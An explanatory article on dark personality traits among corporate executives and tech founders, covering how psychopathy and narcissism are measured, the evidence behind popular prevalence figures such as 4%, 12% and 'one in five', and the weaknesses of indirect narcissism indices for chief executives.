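# Dark personality traits among corporate executives and technology founders

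## What dark traits are and how they are measured

A small number of company heads may come to direct very powerful AI systems. Much of the concern about their character is about dark personality traits, which are marked by disregard for other people's welfare. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) reasoned from the dictators of the twentieth century that someone of similar character with control of advanced AI could do lasting harm, and they wanted reliable ways to screen heads of government and chief executives. How far that worry applies to business leaders depends on what the traits are and how well psychologists can measure them.

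### Psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism

Most research on dark traits has focused on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Psychopathy combines callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Narcissism involves entitlement, a need for admiration and an inflated sense of one's own importance. Machiavellianism is a cynical view of people combined with planned manipulation for one's own ends. It is named after Niccolò Machiavelli, and two psychologists used principles from his handbook for rulers, *The Prince*, in a questionnaire they published in 1970. In 2002, Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped the three traits and called them the dark triad. Many researchers now add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, and call the four traits the dark tetrad.

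Questionnaires measure each trait by asking people whether they agree with certain statements. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) quotes a typical item for Machiavellianism: "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there." Agreeing with "I insist on getting the respect that is due me" counts towards narcissism. One short psychopathy scale includes "It's true that I can be mean to others."

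Managers with different dark traits may react differently when a colleague criticises a project. A strongly Machiavellian manager might say nothing, note the colleague's own mistakes and bring them up months later, when a promotion is at stake. According to O'Boyle and colleagues, people high in Machiavellianism can excuse betraying someone as a pre-emptive move. A strongly narcissistic manager will usually dismiss the criticism, but may retaliate harshly if it was made in front of others. A manager high in psychopathy might immediately insult the colleague or spread a lie, with little thought for the consequences and no remorse afterwards.

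The traits overlap, so people do not sort neatly into types. *Beyond the Pale*, a study of attitudes to quarantine rules, reports correlations among the traits of about 0.25 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychopathy also has two parts, one callous and manipulative and the other impulsive and antisocial, and a person can be high on one and low on the other. Althaus and Baumann think that a person who is high on the callous part and low on the impulsive part is probably more dangerous than someone high on both, since poor self-control tends to get people caught. Short questionnaires do not always measure the same part. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, a 2026 study, used two psychopathy scales because one is closer to callousness and the other to impulsive misbehaviour. Two studies of "psychopathy" can therefore measure rather different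 things.

Narcissism can be grandiose or vulnerable. Grandiose narcissists are outgoing and dominant, while vulnerable narcissists tend to have low self-esteem, take offense easily and envy others. Research on leaders mostly concerns the grandiose kind, which is easy to confuse with overconfidence. Overconfidence means overestimating one's ability, rank or knowledge, and a person can be overconfident without wanting admiration or disregarding others.

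### The D factor

Since the traits tend to go together, some psychologists think they share a core. Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that every dark trait is a version of one underlying disposition, which they named the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They define it as a general tendency to pursue one's own utility at other people's expense, ignoring the harm, accepting it or causing it on purpose, together with beliefs that make this seem justified. Utility here includes money, status, pleasure and a feeling of superiority.

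People justify the harm with different beliefs. As Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) explain in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, one person may feel entitled to more than others, another may see the world as a competitive jungle, and a third may think that stupid people deserve exploitation. D also takes a different form in each trait. Someone high in psychopathy may hardly notice the harm, someone high in Machiavellianism may notice it and not care, and a sadist enjoys it.

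D is modelled on the general factor of intelligence, *g*, which psychologists inferred because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Similarly, in studies of nine dark traits, a single factor accounted for much of what the answers had in common. People's ranking on it stayed fairly stable over four years, and the individual traits rarely improved predictions of behaviour once D was included. In one of their behavioural tests, Moshagen and colleagues gave participants the chance to cheat to escape a tedious search task, and D scores predicted who did.

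Some traits are more closely related to this core than others. Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, gave 16 trait scales to 1,676 adults through a German online panel and extracted a common core from each of 63,002 combinations of the scales. D accounted for almost all of Machiavellianism. Narcissistic admiration, the self-promoting and attention-seeking side of narcissism, fitted worst. A high narcissism score is therefore weaker evidence that a person will harm others than a high Machiavellianism score is. This matters here because much of the research on chief executives is about narcissism.

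*Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, a 2026 paper on testing employees, notes a rival view that D may be little more than the low end of ordinary traits psychologists already measured, either agreeableness or "honesty-humility". A general factor also doesn't prove a single cause, because it only summarizes which answers go together. The dispute has limited consequences for the study of leaders, because on either view dark traits share a readiness to gain at other people's expense.

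### A matter of degree

Research mostly indicates that psychopathy is a matter of degree, although everyday speech treats psychopaths as a separate kind of person. The clearest evidence comes from prisons, where psychologists use the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained assessor uses interviews and records to score 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40.

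Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, used PCL-R ratings of 4,865 prisoners in Canada and the United States to test whether psychopaths form a distinct group. They generated two versions of artificial data, one with psychopaths as a separate class and one with everyone on a continuum. They then ran the same statistical procedures on the real and artificial scores and compared the resulting curves. The real curves matched those from the continuum version. One of the four researchers was Hare, whose checklist, the PCL-R, made the label "psychopath" popular.

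Other psychological traits and disorders also tend to fit a continuum better than a category. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings of this type, on everything from depression to religious fundamentalism, and those that favoured a continuum outnumbered those that favoured a category by five to one. On an index where 0.5 means that both fit equally well and lower values favour a continuum, the average was 0.40. It was 0.30 for the group of personality disorders that includes psychopathy and narcissism, so the evidence for a continuum is stronger there than usual. Guay and colleagues left open the possibility that a measure closer to the underlying biology would reveal a distinct group.

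A "psychopath" in a research paper is someone who scored at or above a cutoff that researchers chose. The usual cutoff on the PCL-R is 30, which Hare proposed as close enough to the textbook picture of the condition, and 19% of the prisoners in the 2007 study reached it. *Few Differences in the Externalizing and Criminal History of Young Violent Offenders* reports that other researchers have proposed 25 for European prisoners. A man who scores 27 is a psychopath by the lower cutoff but not by the usual one. At either cutoff, a single point on one item decides the label. Guay and colleagues wanted courts to stop calling defendants psychopaths and to describe them instead as "high on measures of psychopathy".

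Estimates of how common psychopathy is also depend on how it is measured. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and estimated 4.5%. With the PCL-R alone, the estimate drops to 1.2%, with a margin of error that extends to zero, as the essay *What is malevolence?* points out. Individual studies of particular groups have reported 6%, 12% and 21%, according to *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*. These percentages mean little without the instrument and cut-off used, and percentages from different instruments cannot be compared.

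### Four kinds of measure

**Clinical rating.** The PCL-R is the leading example. Its great strength is that the assessor can check what a person says against the record, but its main source of error is that the rating can be no better than that record. Guay and colleagues criticised earlier studies in which raters saw only files. Prison files focus on flagrant antisocial acts and often lack information on charm or callousness, so raters fill the gaps by guessing from related items. Critics also object that the checklist gives too much weight to criminal behaviour. A callous person who has never been charged can score low. Researchers have nevertheless used the PCL-R on corporate managers, who seldom have a file of that kind.

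**Self-report questionnaires** are cheap, quick and by far the most common measure. O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people, and all of them used self-reported trait scores. The obvious source of error is that people flatter themselves, some on purpose and some through lack of insight. Still, respondents with nothing at stake admit to a surprising amount. *What is malevolence?* describes a data set of more than 37,000 people in which 14.5% strongly agreed that it is wise to keep track of information to use against others later. An applicant for a senior job has a strong reason to answer differently, and the applicants who do so most skilfully may be the ones a board should worry about. A smaller distortion arises because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Items worded in the opposite direction help correct for this, but an early 93-item measure of D had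 only ten.

**Ratings by colleagues or experts.** Althaus and Baumann suggested asking peers and former associates, since a clever person can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. Colleagues have seen how someone behaves in situations with real stakes, but they may also hold a grudge or owe that person their career. Experts who rate a leader from a distance, as psychologists and historians have done with American presidents, already know how the leader's career turned out. Althaus and Baumann concede that observers probably see more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the signs in leaders who did good. If so, the raters' bias produces part of any link between dark traits and bad outcomes.

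Few chief executives will take a personality test for a researcher, so some studies use indirect signs, such as how often executives say "I" in interviews or how large their portraits are in annual reports. The executives had no reason to fake these signs, but the signs can have causes other than personality. A communications department may have drafted the words, and a designer may have picked the photograph.

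The methods have different errors, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a large sample from one method. Adding more questionnaires, for example, does not correct for people describing themselves too favorably.

### Three questions that people run together

Claims about dark traits in leaders can concern three separate questions: whether a trait is more common among leaders than among other people, whether it helps people become leaders, and what it does once they hold power. To show that a trait is more common among leaders, researchers have to compare them with other people on the same measure. To show that it helps people rise, they also need data on candidates who tried and failed, or records that begin before anyone was promoted. To show its effects once leaders hold power, they have to examine how those leaders behave and how their organisations perform.

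Executives could score higher on psychopathy than the public even if psychopathy did not help their careers. Sex alone could produce some of the gap, because most senior executives are men, and Sanz-García and colleagues found higher rates of psychopathy in men than in women. Ambition could also contribute. *What is malevolence?* separates the motivation to gain power from the ability to gain it and the ability to keep it. If people high in narcissism apply for more top jobs, they will fill more of them even where no selection committee prefers them. Holding power may also change people.

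Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence, which means becoming a leader or being seen as one, from leadership effectiveness, which means how well a leader performs. A trait can help someone become a leader but make them worse at leading. O'Boyle and colleagues expected narcissism to have this effect, because confidence and dominance impress people before a promotion, while arrogance and ignoring feedback do harm once someone has authority. They expected psychopathy and Machiavellianism to do less harm in people with authority, because detachment and political skill suit a manager's role better than a junior one, and people who have been promoted have probably learned to hide their worse habits.

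The pooled results concern mostly ordinary employees. People higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy tended to perform worse at their jobs, and people higher in any of the three traits tended to commit more workplace misconduct, such as theft and bullying. Together, the traits explained a moderate share of the differences in misconduct but not in performance. Of the 146 samples, 60 came from law enforcement and 11 from managerial settings. The results are therefore weak evidence about chief executives, and they don't prove that dark traits hold people back.

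### How a weak correlation changes an extreme group

Most correlations between personality and success are small, and readers tend either to dismiss them or to greatly overestimate their importance. Simple arithmetic helps in interpreting them.

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. When scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the average and about 2.3% score more than two above it. A correlation describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a trait and career success have a correlation of 0.1, people who are one standard deviation above average in success are, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation above average in the trait. Differences in the trait then account for 1% of the variation in success (0.1 squared).

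Now let only the most successful 1% reach the top. On a bell curve that group begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average level of success, and its members average 2.67. Their average on the trait is then

0.1 × 2.67 ≈ 0.27

standard deviations above the population's. Nobody would notice a difference of that size on meeting them.

The far end of the scale changes more. Call a person "very high" in the trait if they score more than two standard deviations above the population average. The top group is almost as varied as everyone else (its standard deviation is 0.995 of the population's), but its centre has moved 0.27 closer to the line. The distance left to cover is

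(2 − 0.27) ÷ 0.995 ≈ 1.74

and about 4.1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Among 1,000 people at the top there would be 41 who are very high in the trait, where 1,000 people chosen at random would include 23.

The share of people who are very high in the trait nearly doubles in the top group, but 96% of that group still falls below the cutoff. Both figures reflect the same weak correlation, and a writer can alarm or reassure readers by quoting only one. A person who is very high in the trait has about a 1.8% chance of reaching the top, compared with 1% for people in general. Stricter selection has a limited further effect. If only one person in 10,000 succeeds, the top group's average rises to about 0.40 standard deviations above the population mean, and the share who are very high in the trait rises to a little over 5%.

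This calculation assumes that the trait and success are both normally distributed and that the relation between them is a straight line. Either assumption may be wrong. If moderate boldness helps a career and extreme boldness ruins it, the top group could be bolder on average than the population and still contain a smaller share of extremely bold people. Random error in questionnaires has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low because it weakens the observed correlation. The Machiavellianism scales that O'Boyle and colleagues reviewed had an average reliability of 0.75 (1 would mean no random error), and at that level an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true one of nearly 0.12. The calculation also can't identify cause, because the result would be 4.1% whether the trait helped people to rise, made them keener to try, or developed after they had arrived.

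## How common psychopathy is among executives

Popular articles put the share of psychopaths among business leaders at about 4%, 12% or "one in five". Researchers got these numbers with different instruments and cut-offs, and few of the people they tested ran a company. Only the 4% figure comes from the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), and it represents eight people who met the cut-off.

### The study behind the 4% figure

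In 2002 Robert Hare told a meeting of Canadian police that some psychopaths are in the boardroom. He was answering a question from someone who turned out to be a journalist, and within days newspapers in several countries had repeated the remark. At the time, researchers had little evidence beyond anecdotes and a few small studies. Companies rarely let psychologists look for psychopathy among their staff, partly for fear of lawsuits.

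*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) used records from seven American companies, which Paul Babiak could get because he already advised the companies on leadership and staff problems. They let him use the records for research provided that he kept the data confidential and analysed it only after his work for them had ended. The smallest company had 150 employees and the largest more than 40,000. The sample was 203 people whom the companies had chosen for management development, which means training for staff they expect to lead. About 78% were men, and the average age was 46. Twenty-one were chief executives, presidents or division presidents, 51 were vice-presidents, 41 were directors, 42 were managers or supervisors, and 45 managed nobody.

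Babiak rated all 203 himself. He interviewed them, watched them at work and on social occasions, and talked to their bosses, peers and subordinates, in some cases for up to two years. This partly made up for executives having no prison file for a rater to check. Two of the 20 items, on breaking the conditions of release from custody and on committing many kinds of crime, did not apply to managers, so he left them out and scaled up the score from the other 18.

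Eight managers (3.9%) scored 30 or more, the usual research threshold, which about 15% of male offenders reach. The highest score was 34. Nobody had given the full PCL-R to a large sample of the public, so the researchers converted the managers' scores to the scale of a shorter screening version, which runs from 0 to 24 and had community data. They multiplied each score by 24/40, which turns 30 into 18. On this scale, 3% of the managers scored 18 or more, compared with 0.2% of an American community sample. (Rounding may explain why 3.9% became 3%.) The shares scoring 13 or more, which some researchers treat as possible psychopathy, were 5.9% and 1.2%.

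Most retellings mention only the highest scorers. Four in five of the managers scored between 0 and 3 out of 40, and the average for the whole group was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders. On the converted scale, the managers averaged 2.17, slightly below the community's 2.67. The typical manager in these companies therefore had, if anything, fewer psychopathic traits than the typical member of the public, while a small group had far more. A weak correlation between psychopathy and success could not produce this pattern by itself, because it would enlarge the extreme group by shifting the whole distribution upwards, and the managers' average was no higher than the community's.

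Scores were also unrelated to rank. The correlation between PCL-R score and management level was 0.02, and high scorers were no more or less likely to be on the company's list of "high potential" staff. Babiak and colleagues gave job titles for seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more: two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors and one person in another management post. None of the seven was a chief executive. Some later accounts wrongly reported that high scorers tended to hold higher positions, including *Workplace psychopathy* (Fradera, 2013), a digest for the British Psychological Society.

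The evidence on whether psychopathy is related to seniority is mixed. Croom, Fritzon and Brooks (2021), in *Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships*, tested two samples of executives, one made up entirely of purchasing executives, and did find a significant relation.

### How colleagues rated the high scorers

For about 140 of the participants, the companies had also collected "360-degree" ratings, in which five to ten colleagues anonymously judge a person's skills. Colleagues tended to rate people with higher psychopathy scores better on communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27), but worse on management style (−0.49) and teamwork (−0.71, a very strong correlation for this kind of research). Ratings of leadership skill had almost no relation to psychopathy (0.04). Bosses tended to give high scorers worse performance appraisals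 (−0.41). The nine people who scored 25 or more were rated higher than everyone else on communication but lower on all the other measures, including strategy and creativity.

The true correlation is probably weaker than −0.71. Babiak's scores and the colleagues' ratings were collected separately, but he based his scores partly on what bosses, peers and subordinates told him, and some of them presumably also filled in the rating forms. A colleague who disliked someone could have influenced both the score and the rating.

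Babiak and colleagues concluded that psychopathic traits have more to do with style than with substance, and that some high scorers used their verbal skills to overcome bad reviews. They noted that a selection panel can easily mistake grandiosity for confidence, manipulation for persuasion, and a lack of feeling for coolness under pressure. The data offer some support. High scorers tended to have poor appraisals but were no less likely to make the high-potential list, so something seems to have made up for their reviews. But the companies had already picked everyone in the sample, so anyone with poor reviews must have impressed them in some other way. That kind of selection can make charm and poor performance correlate even if nobody manipulated anyone.

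A few cases suggest that the companies sometimes acted on problems with participants' work or conduct. During the research, they dismissed two of the 203 participants for poor performance, neither a high scorer. They disciplined two high scorers and put them on probation, one for conflict with a boss and the other for poor technical work. Both kept their jobs, at least for a time, and took legal action against their employers.

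### How firm the 3.9% is

Eight out of 203 is a small number to generalise from. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 8%. The community figure is even less reliable, because Sanz-García and colleagues list that sample as 514 people, and 0.2% of 514 is one person. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap. If managers and the public had the same underlying rate, a split of six managers to one member of the public would occur about three times in a thousand. But nobody can tell from these data how large the gap is. If one more person in the community sample had scored 18, "fifteen times as common" would have been about seven times.

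The two samples differed in more than occupation. The community sample was 38% men and had an average age of 31, while 78% of the managers were men. Men generally score higher on psychopathy, which could explain some of the difference in scores, although sex made no difference to scores among Babiak's managers. The community sample also took the screening test itself, while the managers' scores were converted from another test.

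A bigger problem is that Babiak was the only rater and knew the people he was rating. He consulted Hare and another trained psychologist on some cases, but nobody else scored the managers independently. His ratings of different items agreed very closely (an internal consistency of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum). The researchers took this as a sign of reliability, but it could also mean that he formed an overall impression of each person and let it influence every rating. The highest scores could reflect the same problem. If psychopathy is a matter of degree, scores should thin out towards the top, but eight people scored 30 or more and only one scored between 25 and 29. With so few people, that could be chance.

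The sample was also not random, as Babiak and colleagues acknowledged, and it is hard to tell in which direction this biased the result. Companies may have kept their most difficult employees out of management development, or they may have favoured the charming ones. Firms that admit a researcher interested in problem employees may also be unusual.

The study provides almost no information about chief executives. Even if none of the 21 chief executives and presidents scored 30 or more, the true rate in such people could be anywhere from zero to about 16%. The only other PCL-R work on chief executives is even smaller. According to WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite*, Günter Stahl and two co-authors rated six who were known for their part in some of the largest frauds in history. All six scored above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. Six people are too few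 to establish a rate, but psychopathy should be more likely in this group than among other chief executives, so the result is a reason not to infer psychopathy from misconduct.

### What share of the public is psychopathic

Any claim that executives are several times more psychopathic than other people depends on the rate used for other people. Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that rate at 1.2% from studies that used the PCL-R or a version of it, and at 5.4% from studies that used other measures, mostly questionnaires. The margins of error are wide, reaching 3.7% for the first estimate and running from 1.9% to 9.5% for the second. The 1.2% estimate also includes Babiak's managers, so the rate for everyone else is probably a little lower. In the studies that reported the sexes separately, the rate was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women.

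Babiak's 3.9% is about three times the pooled 1.2%. This is a more cautious ratio than the fifteen implied by the comparison he and his colleagues made.

Sanz-García and colleagues also split the samples by where the people came from. The rate was 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% in organisations. The figure for organisations adds little independent support for a high rate among executives. It comes from only three samples, with 668 people in total. One is Babiak's, and another is the source of the "one in five" claim. The third is an Australian advertising agency where about a tenth of the people tested were senior managers and nearly half were low-level employees. The gap between organisations and other settings persisted after the researchers adjusted for the type of instrument, which is some evidence of a real difference. But students were also well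 above the community rate after the same adjustment, so the higher rate was not unique to organisations.

### Where "12%" and "one in five" came from

The 12% figure became widely known through *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*, a 2021 opinion piece in the business magazine Fortune by Simon Croom, a professor of supply chain management. Croom wrote that 12% of senior corporate leaders show a range of psychopathic traits and that psychopathy is therefore up to 12 times more common among them than in the general population. He did not give a sample size or name a test.

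The test was the Psychopathic Personality Inventory–Revised (PPI-R), a self-report questionnaire, according to *Corporate Psychopathy* (Fritzon, Brooks and Croom, 2020), a book he edited with two psychologists. The "12 times" therefore comes from dividing a self-report figure by the 1% that researchers get with the PCL-R, which uses a different scale.

How much Croom's 12% figure matters depends on the cut-off used on the PPI-R. In the studies where their cut-off is known, Brooks and Fritzon used a T score of 65, which is one and a half standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about 6.7% of people score that high. If Croom used the same cut-off, 12% is less than twice the expected share, and a group would reach it with an average only a third of a standard deviation above the public's.

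The same book reports a doctoral study in which Nathan Brooks gave the PPI-R to three groups and applied the same cut-off to each. Seven of 60 business people (11.7%) scored above it, compared with 21 of 115 people from the community (18.3%) and four of 44 offenders (9.1%). The samples are too small to rank the groups with any confidence, since the interval around the business figure alone runs from about 5% to 23%, but the results don't show that business people stand out. They also raise doubts about what the questionnaire measures, because convicted offenders didn't exceed the cut-off more often than the other groups.

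Part of the answer is that the PPI-R counts boldness. One of its three main components, fearless dominance, covers social confidence, calm under pressure and willingness to take risks. The others are self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness. Brooks found that his business group scored higher on fearless dominance than the other two groups, and he and his co-authors accept that a high score on this component alone does not make someone a psychopath. Many people would want a surgeon or a pilot to have this trait. An executive's high PPI-R total can therefore reflect a mix of harmful and mostly harmless traits.

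The "one in five" figure comes from the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, a press release for a conference in September 2016. Brooks and his colleagues had tested 261 supply chain professionals and found "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits in 21%, which the release called comparable to prison populations. The release also said the researchers had developed a screening tool that they hoped businesses would use, so they had an interest in the problem looking large.

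Sanz-García and colleagues list the test as the PPI-R, with a cut-off of 65. The prison rates come from the PCL-R, so the comparison with prisons has the same flaw as Croom's "12 times". The 21% is still about three times the 6.7% expected at that cut-off, which is striking if the sample was typical of the profession.

The participants bought and managed supplies, but the press described them as executives. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* placed psychopaths in "the CEO office" and described the group as 261 senior American executives, whereas Sanz-García and colleagues describe them as members of an Australian organisation. An article on Big Think, a popular science website, later repeated both the 12% and the one-in-five figures, and applied the second to chief executives.

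A retraction has added to the confusion. In 2016 Fritzon and Brooks published a review article that contained the one-in-five claim. The journal withdrew it in June 2017 because of a problem with the text, not the data (Retraction Watch, 2018). Fritzon said she had paraphrased a summary of an existing theory from another student's thesis, which she was examining, believing it came from Brooks's. By January 2018 the two had rewritten and resubmitted the article and were waiting to hear whether the journal would republish it. The data on the 261 professionals appeared separately, in a book chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues about the new screening questionnaire. The retraction therefore does not refute the 21% figure, but that figure is based on self-reports from supply chain professionals, not chief executives.

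The table sets out the main figures by instrument.

| Who was tested | Number | Instrument and cut-off | Share above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals in seven US companies | 203 | PCL-R, 30 | 3.9% |
| US community sample | 514 | PCL screening version, 18 | 0.2% |
| Supply chain professionals | 261 | PPI-R, 1.5 standard deviations above average | 21% |
| Business sample | 60 | same | 11.7% |
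| Community sample | 115 | same | 18.3% |
| Offenders | 44 | same | 9.1% |
| Finance workers in New York | 55 | PPI-R, 2 standard deviations above average | 7.3% |

The last row is from a 2014 study that Fritzon and colleagues discuss in their book. It represents four people, compared with the one or two expected from a bell curve. Total scores were unrelated to rank in the company. Fearless dominance was higher among people who earned between $100,000 and $200,000 a year than among those who earned less or more.

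Another popular claim, that chief executive is the job with the most psychopaths, comes from an online survey by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, in which 5,400 people completed a psychopathy questionnaire and gave their occupation. Chief executives scored highest, ahead of lawyers and people in radio and television, while care workers and nurses scored lowest. Priests were also in the top ten. The survey ranked jobs by their level of psychopathic traits and did not count the psychopaths in each one. It probably included few chief executives, since the respondents were spread over so many occupations, and nobody checked that the people who gave that job title actually held it.

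### Whether psychopathic traits help people become leaders

Studies of leaders in general give some idea of whether psychopathic traits help a career. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples and found that psychopathic traits had a weak positive correlation with leadership emergence and a weak negative one with leadership effectiveness. The traits had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people and pay attention to them as individuals.

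The three researchers started from headlines such as "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath" and concluded that the concern may be overblown. In a press release from Iowa State University (2018), Marcus Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite. According to the same release, without screening, the rate at which people with these tendencies get management jobs can be "quite dramatic". Both statements can be true because even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share of very high scorers in the top 1%.

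The overall averages hide a difference between men and women. In men, psychopathic tendencies were weakly and positively correlated with both becoming a leader and being an effective one. In women, they were almost unrelated to becoming a leader and negatively correlated with effectiveness. Peter Harms attributed this to a double standard, saying, "Men are getting away with it." That is plausible, because effectiveness in these studies mostly meant ratings by bosses, colleagues, subordinates or the leaders themselves. If raters excuse ruthlessness in men but punish it in women, the correlations will differ even when the behaviour is the same. The behaviour may have differed as well. Because men run most large companies, the result for men is the relevant one for those companies, and it is less reassuring than the overall average.

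Landay and colleagues also found that all of these relations were slightly curved. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggested that there may be an optimal level of psychopathic tendencies for a leader. A leader with very little boldness may hesitate over hard decisions, while one who is reckless and nasty frightens people without improving their work. If the chance of promotion followed a similar curve, that would limit the number of extreme scorers in top jobs.

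The pooled results include no separate figure for heads of large companies. Most of the research also compares people at one point in time, so it can't show whether the traits or the job came first. One exception is a long-term study of disagreeable people at work.

### Psychopathic traits and job performance

The latest evidence mostly goes against the idea that psychopathic traits make people good at their jobs and so help them win promotion on merit. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, combined 166 samples totalling 49,350 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, reports that people with more psychopathic traits performed worse at their main tasks and did less of the voluntary work that keeps an organisation running, such as helping colleagues. They also did more deliberate harm, from taking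 overlong breaks to sabotage and bullying. O'Boyle and colleagues had already found lower performance and more misconduct in 2012.

Roth and Klehe separated primary psychopathy, roughly the callous and manipulative part, from secondary psychopathy, roughly the impulsive part. Most of the harm came from secondary psychopathy. Primary psychopathy also tended to be harmful, but less so.

Rank, age and length of service also affected how strongly psychopathy was related to behaviour at work. Fradera, summarising a 2013 review by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld, noted that in earlier pooled data psychopathy had an even weaker effect on work outcomes among people in authority. O'Boyle and colleagues had expected this. Employers may have got rid of the worst performers before they reached that level, so those who remained would look harmless by comparison. Fewer people may also be in a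 position to report what a senior manager does.

The damage is also hard to judge because, as Smith and Lilienfeld pointed out, many studies have the same person rate both the boss's personality and results. An employee who resents a manager may rate him as callous and incompetent, and one who has been charmed may do the opposite, so some of the correlation between the two ratings comes from the rater's feelings.

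Ordinary performance management is likely to remove more employees with the impulsive, hostile kind of psychopathy than with the cold, calculating kind. Impulsive, hostile employees miss targets and start quarrels, so an employer who pays attention to performance has reason to stop promoting them. Cold, calculating employees have fewer such problems on their records, and Althaus and Baumann consider their kind of psychopathy more dangerous in someone with great power.

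## Narcissism in chief executives

Researchers have published far more on narcissism than on psychopathy in chief executives, partly because they found ways to measure narcissism without the executives' cooperation. The standard questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), presents pairs of statements, such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". A person's score is the number of times they pick the more narcissistic statement. Heads of large companies seldom take the NPI, so most researchers use existing documents and recordings instead.

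### Scoring executives from a distance

All of the usual indirect measures have an intuitive link to narcissism, and all of them have other possible causes.

| What researchers record | Why it might show narcissism | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the executive's photograph in the annual report | A vain person wants to be seen, preferably alone | A designer's taste, house style, or a company introducing a new leader |
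| Pay divided by the pay of the second-in-command | People who feel superior expect to earn much more than their colleagues | The board's pay committee, or the lack of a strong deputy |
| "I" and "me" in interviews, as opposed to "we" | Self-absorption | The interviewer's questions, coaching, or a decision the executive really did take alone |
| Size of signature | A large signature may reflect a large self-image | Handwriting habits, the space on the page, or plain self-confidence |
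| Strangers' ratings of video clips | Viewers can see arrogance and self-display | Liveliness, media training, or what the raters already know about the person |

Some of these signs may reflect power more than vanity. An executive who dominates a weak board can get a large photograph and a large salary, and other researchers have used the same indicators to measure dominance. Video ratings come closest to an ordinary personality assessment, because the raters watch behaviour. But Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) point out in *Narcissism and Leadership* that extraversion is among the easiest traits to judge accurately in others, and narcissists tend to be extraverted. A talkative executive with no sense of entitlement could easily get a high score from a short clip.

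### The study that started the method

Most of this research goes back to *It's all about me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007), which studied 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. It used five indicators of narcissism: the prominence of the executive's photograph in the annual report, how often press releases named the executive, the executive's use of "I" and similar words in interviews, and two pay ratios, one for cash and one for shares and other non-cash pay. For the first indicator, executives scored four points if they were photographed alone and the picture filled more than half a page, and one point if there was no photograph. The average of the five indicators became known as the narcissism index. An early version also counted the length of the executive's entry in *Who's Who*, according to *The Chief Egotistical Officer*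 (American Management Association, 2019).

The two researchers compared the indicators from each executive's second and third years in the job with what the company did afterwards. Companies whose leaders scored higher changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. They had bigger wins and losses, and their results fluctuated more from year to year. On average, though, they did no better or worse than other companies. AMA reports that the researchers had expected computing to suit bold leaders and thought narcissism might do more harm in steadier industries.

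To check the index, five securities analysts used a short definition of narcissism to rate 39 of the executives. Their ratings correlated very strongly with the index (0.82). But analysts follow companies for a living, so they already knew which executives had made spectacular acquisitions, and they may have inferred narcissism from the same conduct that the index was supposed to predict.

### Problems with the index

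Later researchers copied the method widely, often in a reduced form. Many dropped the pronoun measure because it agreed poorly with the other indicators or because too few interviews were available. Indicators that all measure narcissism should at least agree with one another. Of 43 studies that scored nearly 15,000 chief executives in this way, only six, covering about 5% of the executives, reported enough agreement to meet the usual standard. Ten of the 43 used a single indicator. An attempt to repeat the original procedure on three new samples of chief executives also found too little agreement to meet the standard.

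A more direct test compares the index with the NPI in the same people. In an online simulation, 601 people played the head of a large American company. They chose a photograph for the annual report, set their own pay and their deputy's, and picked passages for press releases, then took the NPI. The correlation between their index and NPI scores was only 0.26. Among 97 real managing directors and chief executives in Germany, it was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from zero.

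The simulation also showed that business results can change the index. The online players made themselves more prominent after a good year, while the German directors did so after a bad one. These were choices in a game, and the heads of large companies might behave differently. Still, a link between the index and a company's performance could mean that performance affected the photograph.

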